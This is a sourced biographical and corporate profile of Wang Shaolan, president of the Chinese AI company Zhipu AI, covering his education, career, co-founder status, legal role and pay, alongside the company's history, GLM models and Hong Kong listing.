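# Wang Shaolan, president of Zhipu AI: education, posts and role in the company

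## What is Zhipu AI, and how did it come out of Tsinghua University?

Wang Shaolan is a co-founder of Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops large language models, and publicly uses the title of president (*zongcai* in Chinese). The financial data site Alpha Spread lists Wang as "Co-Founder & Deputy GM" (deputy general manager). Both are senior management titles. Zhipu began as an offshoot of a university research group and had a market value of about US$62 billion in August 2026.

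### The Knowledge Engineering Group and AMiner

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) in the computer science department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Turing Post's *What is Z.ai?* names the group, while South China Morning Post's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology* mentions only the department. KEG's research topics are harder to document. An anonymous web page, zsjunai's *House · Zhipu AI (GLM)*, credits Li Juanzi, Tang Jie and others with founding the group and lists its subjects as knowledge graphs, social network analysis and graph mining. The page is weak evidence, though the subjects fit what the company later built.

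A knowledge graph stores facts as labeled links between things such as people, papers and institutions. One link might record that a researcher wrote a paper, and another that the paper cites an earlier one. Graph mining means looking for patterns in such a network, such as a group of people who keep publishing together or an old paper that a whole field builds on. Social network analysis applies much the same methods to networks of people.

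KEG put these ideas to use in AMiner, which Tang started in March 2006 under the name ArnetMiner. It is a system for searching and analyzing academic papers and the people who write them. It resembles Google Scholar, but users can look for the experts in a field as well as its literature. Much of the difficulty is in working out which papers share an author, since dozens of scientists may publish as "J. Li" and one scientist may publish under several spellings. According to zsjunai, this work produced a graph with millions of entries, drawn from academic papers, years before anyone was building large language models.

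### The company of 2019

Zhipu was established as a limited liability company on 11 June 2019, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, a stock exchange filing made under its English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

The shareholder list partly shows who came to the company from the university. Xiong, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *领先的独立大语言模型公司，产品矩阵快速扩张*, a research note from the Chinese broker Guosen Securities, use the company's prospectus to describe its controlling shareholders as of January 2026. Five people have agreed to vote together: Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Xu Bin and Zhang Peng. Zsjunai names Tang and Li as the founders of KEG. Li owns 0.76 per cent of the company and is a non-executive director, with a board seat but no management job. Tang owns 6.10 per cent, by far the largest personal holding of the five.

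Most of the group's power comes from three partnerships that together own 22.88 per cent of the company and that Liu controls as general partner. With the personal stakes, the group has 30.22 per cent. Two of the partnerships hold shares for employees, according to *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (Liu and Zhou, 2026), a similar note from GF Securities. Neither broker names Wang in the controlling group. Wang may well own shares through one of the employee partnerships, but the brokers do not break those down by person.

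Wang Shaolan was also not on the board that Knowledge Atlas Technology named in a filing of 19 December 2025, three weeks before the listing. Wang Meng, whom the filing names as a non-executive director, is a different person. The public documents show no directorship or declared share of control for Wang Shaolan, so any influence Wang has at Zhipu rests on a management post.

The terms on which Tsinghua transferred its technology to Zhipu are unclear. AMiner now belongs to Zhipu, so at least that system passed from the university to the company at some point. In their outline of the company's history, Xiong and colleagues mention no licence, patent assignment or price, and they do not name Tsinghua or any of its holding companies among the shareholders. Their table lists 48.74 per cent of the shares under "other shareholders", which could include a university stake of almost any plausible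 size. The size of any stake Tsinghua kept in 2019, or still held by 2026, is therefore unknown.

### One company, several names

Zhipu AI has changed its English name more than once, so filings and press reports that mention Wang use different names for the company. On 26 March 2025 it converted from a limited liability company into a joint stock company, the form that Chinese law requires for a public listing, and took the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its Chinese name kept "Zhipu Huazhang" and gained two characters meaning "joint stock". The *pu* in Zhipu is also the last syllable of *zhishi tupu*, the Chinese term for a knowledge graph, so "Knowledge Atlas" is closer to the Chinese name than it looks.

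| Name | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Registered English name from June 2019 to March 2025; South China Morning Post still uses it as a topic heading |
| Knowledge Atlas Technology | Registered English name from March 2025 to July 2026, and so the name in the prospectus and the 2025 results |
| Zhipu, or Zhipu AI | The everyday name in China and in much of the foreign press |
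| Z.ai | The brand abroad since July 2025 |
| Z.AI Co., Ltd. | Registered English name since July 2026 |

Journalists tend to give both the company's full name and its familiar one. Beijing Daily's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) calls it "Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd., better known as Zhipu", and most readers will find "Zhipu" more useful.

### From knowledge graphs to GLM

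Some of Zhipu's work continued KEG's. The South China Morning Post credits the company with knowledge graphs on the scale of billions of entries. But Zhipu soon turned to language models. Xiong and colleagues date the start of work on GLM, the General Language Model, to 2020, a year after the company's founding and more than two years before ChatGPT made such systems famous.

GLM began as a method for training a language model, which its developers published at a computational linguistics conference in May 2022. The training program removes random stretches of a passage, such as "the capital of" from "Beijing is the capital of China". The model then fills in the missing words one at a time, using the text around the gap and the words it has already filled in. The models behind ChatGPT learn by continuing a text from left to right, without seeing what comes after. An older family of models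 learned by filling gaps, but predicted each missing word separately. GLM's developers combined the two approaches, hoping that one model could both understand a passage and write fluently.

The first large model of the series, GLM-10B, followed in 2021. It had ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. In the same year Zhipu opened a platform for customers to use its models. Liu and Zhou call GLM China's first proprietary framework for large pre-trained models, and the company profile on the financial site etnet makes the same claim in nearly the same words. The similar wording suggests that both repeat the company's own description, so they count as a single source with an interest in the claim.

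GLM-130B came out in 2022, with thirteen times as many parameters. Zhipu released it with open weights, meaning that others could download the trained parameters and run the model themselves. CodeGeeX, a model for writing code, appeared the same year. ChatGLM, a version for conversation, followed in 2023. In March of that year Zhipu published ChatGLM-6B, which was small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Zhipu Qingyan, the company's chatbot for the Chinese public, was in the first group of such products to clear the government's registration process.

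In 2024 Zhipu expanded its range with the general model GLM-4, a video generator and AutoGLM, an agent that operates phone apps for the user. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it, citing national security. Zhipu went on to release GLM-4.5 in July 2025 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software, and GLM-5 in February 2026. According to Xiong and colleagues, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion in the previous generation. It uses only 40 billion of them on any one piece of text, which makes it much cheaper to run than the total suggests. Three updates followed within six months, the latest being GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026.

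### How the company earns its money

Zhipu gives away its models, so it makes its money mainly by installing them on customers' own machines, where banks, state bodies and other large organisations can keep their data in house. This work brought in 73.7 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and the rest came from customers who use the models over the internet. By Liu and Zhou's figures, Zhipu had 95 institutional customers for installed models and 3,061 for online use on 30 June 2025. The prospectus also gives a figure of more than 8,000 institutions, which may include everyone the company has ever served. Five customers supplied 40 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025, down from 61.5 per cent in 2023. Winning and keeping a few dozen big contracts is a job for managers at least as much as for researchers, which is one reason to study the executives who are not known for their research.

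Knowledge Atlas Technology's revenue grew from about 60 million yuan in 2022 to 724 million in 2025. Its losses also grew, and it reported a loss of 4.7 billion yuan for 2025. It reported research spending of 3.2 billion yuan that year, more than four times its revenue, and ended the year with 1,094 permanent employees.

The press often describes Zhipu as China's largest independent developer of language models. The claim is based on 2024 revenue, which the consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated for the prospectus. "Independent" excludes the technology giants, one of which ranked ahead of Zhipu. Zhipu was second in the whole market with a 6.6 per cent share, just ahead of the next two competitors, which had 6.4 and 6.1 per cent.

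### The Hong Kong listing

Zhipu needed outside money to cover losses on this scale. Alibaba, Tencent and others invested 2.5 billion yuan in 2023, and in April 2025 Zhipu took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public in mainland China. It listed in Hong Kong first, where trading began on 8 January 2026 under the stock code 2513. The offer price was HK$116.20 a share, and Reuters, in *Chinese tech companies, led by Zhipu AI, to rise in Hong Kong*, expected the shares to open 3.3 per cent above it. Small investors had applied for more than a thousand times the shares on offer to them, according to etnet.

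On the day the company listed in Hong Kong, Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026) put the amount raised at HK$4.3 billion, with 70 per cent of it meant for research on large models. The final figure, given in the annual results, was HK$5.0 billion in gross proceeds. It was higher because the underwriters had used their right to have the company issue extra shares when demand is strong, as Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Full Exercise of the Over-allotment Option, Stabilizing Actions and End of Stabilization* records.

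The listing also strengthened the company's balance sheet. Earlier investors had bought shares with a right to demand their money back, and accounting rules treat such shares as debt. At the end of 2025 they were recorded at 10.1 billion yuan, which left Zhipu owing 8.1 billion yuan more than it owned. They converted into ordinary equity on the day of the listing.

Cyberport and Beijing Daily both called Zhipu the first company in the world to go public with general-purpose AI models as its main business. Neither source is neutral, since Zhipu is a tenant of Cyberport, a Hong Kong technology park, and Beijing Daily is the newspaper of the company's home city. But Zhipu was at least the first of China's major language-model developers to go public. Its share price had reached HK$243.20 by early February and HK$779 by the time Xiong and colleagues wrote in April, almost seven times what the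 first buyers paid.

Zhipu is still seeking a mainland listing. In February 2026 it withdrew its April 2025 application and filed a new one, as TMTPost reported in *Zhipu Files New IPO Registration Guidance* (2026). The company is now aiming for a quicker route to the Sci-Tech Innovation Board, the Shanghai exchange's market for technology companies.

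## What is known of Wang's education, Tsinghua links and posts?

Most of what is public about Wang Shaolan's life before Zhipu comes from a short entry in the company's prospectus of 30 December 2025 for its Hong Kong listing. A website called saranormous hosts an unofficial English copy, in which some tables are out of order and an introductory summary understates Zhipu's early revenue tenfold. The filing's own text is more reliable where it can be checked against other documents. It lists the same nine directors that Knowledge Atlas Technology had named eleven days earlier, and its figure for the controlling shareholders' stake matches the brokers' 30.22 per cent. The names and dates in Wang's entry are probably right too, though they are a company's account of its own executive.

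The entry lists Wang's name as 王紹蘭 (王绍兰 in simplified characters) with the title "Mr." The title indicates that Wang is a man, which is useful because *lan* ("orchid") is more common in women's names. He was 52 at the time, so he was born in about 1973.

### Education and early career

Wang received a master's degree in "electronics and electrical drive", a branch of electrical engineering concerned with converting electric power and controlling motors, from Anhui University of Technology in June 1999. The entry lists no other degree, although the chapter lists a bachelor's degree for everyone else. Chinese master's courses normally require a bachelor's degree, so Wang very likely has one too.

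The prospectus gives this outline of his career:

| Date | Degree or post | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | Master's degree, Anhui University of Technology | Start date; any earlier degree |
| June 1999 to August 2001 | No entry | Two years of work or study |
| August 2001 to May 2012 | Beijing O2Micro Microelectronics Development | Job titles and duties |
| July 2012 to June 2013 | Nebula Sunac (Beijing) Technology | Job title and duties |
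| July 2013 to December 2017 | Chief executive officer, Wankang Century Technology (Beijing) | The company's line of business |
| March 2018 to June 2019 | Tsinghua University | Department and job title |
| 11 June 2019 | Joined Zhipu | First job title |
| From 1 July 2019 | Senior management of Zhipu; deputy general manager by December 2025 | Date of the present title |

The longest of these jobs, at almost eleven years, was with the Beijing arm of O2Micro, which designs power-management chips for electronic devices. This field is close to the subject of Wang's degree, but it is unclear from the one-line description of the job whether he designed chips or worked in sales or management.

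Before Zhipu, Wang was chief executive of Wankang Century Technology for four and a half years. It is the only earlier employer for which the prospectus gives his position. Of the four people the chapter calls co-founders, he is the only one whose entry shows that he had already run a business. Liu Debing had been a research engineer at Technicolor's Beijing institute before moving to Tsinghua, and Zhang Peng and Li Juanzi had spent their careers at universities.

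### Fifteen months at Tsinghua

Wang worked at Tsinghua University from March 2018 to June 2019. The prospectus mentions no Tsinghua degree and no earlier connection with the university.

This sets him apart from the researchers around KEG, the university group where Zhipu began. Zhang took all three of his degrees at Tsinghua and worked there for fifteen years. Tech Buzz China's (2026) profile of Li Juanzi lists Zhang and Tang Jie among her former students. Wang arrived in his mid-forties, after nearly seventeen years in industry.

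It is unclear whether Wang worked in KEG. His entry does not mention the group, but this is weak evidence that he did not, because the entries for Liu, Zhang and Li do not mention it either. Tang, Zhang and Liu met in KEG, according to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026). The lack of a Tsinghua degree would not have kept Wang out, since Liu's doctorate is from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

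The prizes listed in the prospectus are slightly better evidence of whether Wang did research with the others. Liu and Li share four science and technology awards, dated 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2024. Zhang also lists the 2024 award, while Wang lists none. The first two predate his arrival at Tsinghua, so only his absence from the later two could suggest that he didn't do research with the others, and prize committees leave out many people who did some of the work. Still, since Wang is a former chief executive with no listed research awards, he seems more likely to have come to handle business than to build knowledge graphs.

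Wang joined the university fifteen months before Zhipu was founded and left in the month of its founding. Tsinghua, or someone in KEG, may have brought him in to help prepare the company, but this is a guess because the prospectus does not name the person who hired him or describe the work.

The prospectus lists 11 June 2019, the day Zhipu was registered, as the date Liu, Zhang, Li and Wang joined the company. Zhang kept working at Tsinghua until December 2020, and Li is still a professor there. Wang's university job ended in June 2019, so he may have been one of the first people to work for Zhipu full time.

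### Was Wang a founder?

The company calls Wang a "co-founder" in its prospectus, the same word it uses for Liu, Zhang and Li. Alpha Spread's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd* lists the same four and adds Tang. Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026) says that Zhang founded the company in 2019 "with Wang Shaolan and others".

Other accounts leave Wang out. Caixin Global describes a founding team of three, with Tang responsible for technology, Zhang for commercialization and Liu for capital operations. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, calls Tang and Li co-founders but identifies Liu as chairman and Zhang as chief executive.

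Some of these differences are not contradictions. A reporter can call Zhang "CEO" without denying that Zhang helped to found the company, and Tang is missing from the prospectus's list of directors and senior managers because he was neither. Caixin Global's list is harder to reconcile with the other accounts, because it presents three people as the whole founding team and excludes both Li and Wang.

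If "founder" means someone whose research made the company possible, Tang and Li have the best claim. Tech Buzz China credits Li with founding the research group KEG in 2001, and Tang started AMiner, the group's academic search system, in 2006. Wang came to Tsinghua in 2018, too late to be a founder in this sense.

DIGITIMES was writing about who controls the votes, and Wang is not among the shareholders who agreed to vote together. This limits his formal power more than it weakens his claim to have been a founder, since a person can help start a company without later joining such a pact.

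In its article, Caixin Global profiles the three men it regards as setting the company's direction. That may explain the short list, but a profile of the leaders is not a reliable source for a full list of who was there at the start.

Wang's claim to be a co-founder rests on having helped to set up and run the company from the beginning. The dates support this, since he joined on the day the company was registered and entered senior management less than three weeks later. It is unknown whether he was also a founder in the narrowest legal sense, as one of the original shareholders. None of these accounts lists the people who held shares in June 2019 or mentions any money that Wang put in.

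The prospectus deserves the most weight because the company and its directors were legally responsible for its contents. The two other sources in Wang's favour are weaker than they seem. Tech Buzz China dates Zhang's doctorate to 2018, seven years earlier than the prospectus does, so its other details may be unreliable. Alpha Spread may have taken its list from the prospectus or from a database that did. It lists 883 employees for Zhipu, the prospectus's figure for June 2025, although the company had 1,094 by the end of that year.

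### Deputy general manager and president

The prospectus gives Wang only one post at Zhipu, deputy general manager. It says he entered senior management on 1 July 2019, but he may have had a different title then. The dates in the prospectus may not show when someone first held a post. For example, it puts Zhang's appointment to senior management at 1 January 2024, while Tech Buzz China has him as chief executive from 2019. The company may have formally reappointed Zhang in 2024, or his earlier position may not have counted as senior management. Wang has the earliest date of the three senior managers in the prospectus. The third, the board secretary Xiao Lei, took up the post twelve days before the document came out.

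Neither the prospectus nor Alpha Spread uses the title of president for Wang, and there is no firm date for when he began to use it. He may have been president and deputy general manager at the same time. Chinese company law counts general managers, their deputies, heads of finance and the board secretaries of listed companies as senior management, but does not mention presidents. The prospectus lists a general manager, a deputy and a board secretary as the three senior managers, so the company may have chosen titles that fit the legal categories and kept "president" for public use. But Wang could also have been president first and deputy general manager later, and the prospectus does not show which explanation is right.

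Wang did not gain a board seat when the company listed, according to the list of directors in etnet's *Company Information*. Alpha Spread's page, also from after the listing, still gives his title as deputy general manager, but this may have been copied from the prospectus, so the title could be out of date. The last confirmed date for Wang in that post is therefore 30 December 2025, and whether he still held it in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

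## What does Wang do beside Zhang Peng and Tang Jie?

Wang Shaolan's duties at Zhipu are poorly documented and less clear than those of the people around him. Formally, he is a deputy to the chief executive, Zhang Peng. The fullest evidence of his work is a December 2022 interview in which he spoke as president about computing costs, products and data.

### Liu, Zhang and Tang

In its July 2026 profile of the founding team, Caixin Global reports that Tang Jie handles technology, Zhang handles commercialization, and the chairman, Liu Debing, handles capital operations. The profile leaves out Wang.

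Tang earned his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2006 and spent the following years on AMiner, an academic search system. Caixin Global describes three turning points at Zhipu. The company committed itself to large models after OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters in late 2021, and later chose to focus on coding tools. As head of technology, Tang presumably had a large part in all three decisions.

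Sources disagree on Tang's title. Alpha Spread lists him only as a co-founder and names a Dr. Bo Zhang as chief scientist. Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, a similar data page updated in May 2026, calls Tang the chief scientist, and so does Caixin Global. Alpha Spread has no biography of Zhang Bo, so its listing is probably wrong or out of date. A veteran Tsinghua AI professor is also called Zhang Bo and may once have advised the company, but this is a guess.

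Zhang Peng was 45 in May 2026. He entered Tsinghua as a student in 1998 and joined KEG, the research group behind Zhipu, after his master's degree in 2005. Tech Buzz China links his doctorate to the university's "Innovation Leader Project". It dates the doctorate to 2018, which conflicts with the prospectus but may be the year he started.

Zhang also usually speaks for the company in the press. When Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, he explained in an interview reported by Huanqiu, the Global Times website, why the company had published the model openly. Two months later he predicted that AI would surpass people only in some respects by 2030, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025).

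Liu has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and came to Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. At Zhipu, he works mainly with investors and regulators. For example, he signed Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026), which denied press reports that the company had withdrawn a filing for its planned mainland listing.

### What a deputy general manager may decide

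China's Company Law, last revised in 2023, gives a deputy general manager no powers of his own. Under Article 126, the board of a joint stock company appoints a general manager, who answers to the board and has whatever powers the board or the company's articles of association grant. Earlier versions listed some of the general manager's powers, such as running daily operations, but the revision dropped the list. Under Article 67, which Article 120 extends to joint stock companies, the general manager nominates deputies, and the board appoints them and sets their pay.

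At Zhipu, Zhang proposes a deputy, and the board, chaired by Liu, accepts or refuses. The deputy has whatever powers the board, the general manager or the articles give him. These could be extensive, such as approving contracts up to a certain value, or very limited. In his present position, Wang cannot be the legal representative, the person who acts in the company's name by virtue of office, because Article 10 reserves that role for a director or the general manager.

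Wang's other title, president (*zongcai*), has no additional legal effect. Some Chinese companies call their general manager *zongcai*, but Zhang is the general manager at Zhipu, so the title must mean something else there. It may show customers and officials that they are dealing with one of the company's most senior people.

### Outside the boardroom

Wang has no vote on the board. He was not among the directors Knowledge Atlas Technology named in December 2025, nor among the nine it named on 7 July 2026:

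| Type of director | Members on 7 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive | Liu Debing, Zhang Peng, Zhang Xiaohan |
| Non-executive | Li Juanzi, Li Jiaqing, Wang Meng |
| Independent non-executive | Yang Qiang, Xie Deren, Xu Wenming |

Only one name had changed since December. Xu Wenming now holds the independent director's seat that was to go to Tang Ying. Wang could not have filled it, because independent directors may not be executives of the company.

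Wang's absence from the board is less striking because only two of its three executive directors, the chairman and the chief executive, are top managers. Simply Wall St describes the third, Zhang Xiaohan, as the "employee director", a seat for a staff representative. Tang is not on the board either, which does not mean he lacks influence.

A manager in Wang's position can still draw up proposals for the board and run large parts of the business, but he has no vote on the budget, the company's strategy or senior appointments, including his own.

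### Shares, votes and pay

Liu controls the most votes at Zhipu, although he owns little of the company in his own name. Simply Wall St gives these figures for personal holdings and pay:

| Person | Office | Personal stake | Pay (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Debing | Chairman | 0.21% | 157.14 |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive and general manager | 0.09% | 68.43 |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist | 6.02% | No data |
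| Wang Shaolan | Deputy general manager | No data | 3.29 |

According to this page, Tang's stake was worth about US$3.3 billion and Liu's about US$115 million. ET Net (2026) credits Liu with 20.82 per cent of the company, counting the unlisted shares of the partnerships he controls.

According to etnet, the five shareholders who vote together, including Liu, Tang and Zhang, each reported an interest in the same 123,042,373 shares on the day of the Hong Kong listing. That is 54.80 per cent of the company's 224.5 million unlisted shares, the percentage etnet lists, and 27.6 per cent of all 445.8 million shares. Brokers put the group's total at 30.22 per cent, probably because they also counted some shares of the class that trades in Hong Kong.

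The group's percentage has probably fallen since then. In July 2026 Zhipu arranged to sell up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, according to a news brief from Public Technologies. If Zhipu sold them all and the group neither bought nor sold any shares, the group was left with about 28.6 per cent.

Even that is close to a veto on the largest decisions. The Company Law requires two thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting to merge the company or change its articles, so the five can block such a proposal by themselves if less than about 86 per cent of the shares are represented at the meeting.

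Wang is not in the group, and etnet does not name him among the other large shareholders. Several entries on its list have no name, but each is for millions of shares and probably belongs to a partnership or fund.

We can infer little about Wang's wealth from this. Hong Kong requires disclosure from directors, chief executives and anyone with at least 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. Five per cent of Zhipu's unlisted shares would be about 11.2 million shares, worth some HK$10 billion at the price on 8 May 2026. Wang could therefore own shares worth billions of Hong Kong dollars without having to report them to the public. But if he holds them through one of the partnerships, Liu decides how to vote them.

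Wang's pay is also hard to compare with Zhang's and Liu's. Simply Wall St puts it at 3.29 million yuan, about a twentieth of Zhang's and a fiftieth of Liu's, but gives no year. Zhang's figure is for 2025, when 96.6 per cent of his pay came from bonuses, including shares and options. In 2024 he earned only about 3 million yuan in total. If Wang's figure is for 2024, he and Zhang earned roughly the same that year. If it is for 2025, Wang had little or no part in the large awards that went to Liu, the chairman, and Zhang, the chief executive.

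### Wang's work and the other executives

Wang's December 2022 interview with the newspaper China Science Daily gives the best view of him at work. A rough English version is available as mendicott's *Zhipu AI* (2022). The article calls Wang the president of Zhipu, so he was using the title by then, three years before the prospectus listed him as deputy general manager.

The newspaper also names a "core team" of Zhang as chief executive, Liu as chairman, and Wang. Caixin Global's later trio has Tang in place of Wang. This need not mean that Wang became less important in between, since a newspaper has an obvious reason to include the man it is interviewing. But it does show that reporters could describe the company's leadership differently depending on whether they were interested in its managers or its science.

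The article calls Wang a "leading innovation doctor" of Tsinghua, probably a clumsy translation of a reference to the Innovation Leader programme, which Tech Buzz China lists for Zhang. Wang may have still been a student on it, because the later prospectus calls him "Mr." and lists no doctorate for him. If so, he was connected to Tsinghua as a student as well as a former employee.

Wang mostly discussed the business side of technology, such as what computing power costs, where customers use the products and how the company organizes its data. He recalled that Zhipu had set up a branch of more than 40 people in Nanjing to collect and clean data for AMiner. They first labeled data by hand, then wrote rules for the work, and eventually passed much of it to AI. His familiarity with the details suggests some responsibility for operations, though a president might know them without having run the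 branch.

It is unclear whether Wang also manages sales, government contracts or partnerships. Caixin Global reports that Zhang is in charge of commercialization, which would cover much of this work, but a chief executive can be responsible for sales while a deputy handles the customers. Wang has been a chief executive before, which would suit him to such a job but doesn't show that he has it.

For a time Zhipu also had a chief operating officer, who would normally manage a company's daily business. Zhang Fan, who had worked at the Chinese internet companies Tencent and Sogou, held the post in mid-2025. TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025) reports his talk at BEYOND Expo, a technology fair, where he described Zhipu's history and strategy, much as a president might have done.

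The division of work between Zhang Fan and Wang is unknown. Zhang Fan was not among the three senior managers in the December 2025 prospectus, and Simply Wall St did not list him in May 2026. He may have left, or the company may not have counted his job as senior management. If he left, some of his work could have passed to Wang.

### Wang on open models and their uses

In the same interview, Wang explained why Zhipu had paid for GLM-130B, the large model it developed with KEG and released for free download in August 2022. Tsinghua researchers had begun discussing a model of this size in December 2021 but could not find enough computing power to train it. In April 2022, Zhipu agreed to provide the computing power for free and rented nearly a hundred servers with Nvidia A100 chips.

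Wang said the monthly rent was "not a small amount for a start-up company". He hoped that letting people use the model directly would help more of them understand and accept large models. He thought the technology would eventually become basic infrastructure for other industries, as cloud computing had. This argument for openness is as much commercial as scientific, since a company that sells models gains when more people know how to use them. Wang did not say who at Zhipu had decided to pay.

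Free download would have meant little if only large companies could run the model. According to the article, two other open models, Meta's OPT and Hugging Face's BLOOM, needed a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100 chips. GLM-130B could run on eight A100s with half as much memory, or on eight older V100s, because its developers had found ways to store the parameters in less space. Even so, such a server was far beyond what a private user would own.

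Wang's comments on deployment were mostly about "digital humans", animated figures that speak or sign. One of Zhipu's had presented news of the 2022 Winter Olympics in sign language on the television programme *Good Morning Beijing*, and later signed commentary on the football World Cup in Qatar. Wang said it had reduced the cost of running the Winter Olympics. He listed job interviews, customer service and broadcasting as other uses, and said Zhipu would look for partners to find more.

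Wang did not discuss AI safety in the interview, and no other public remark of his on the subject can be traced.
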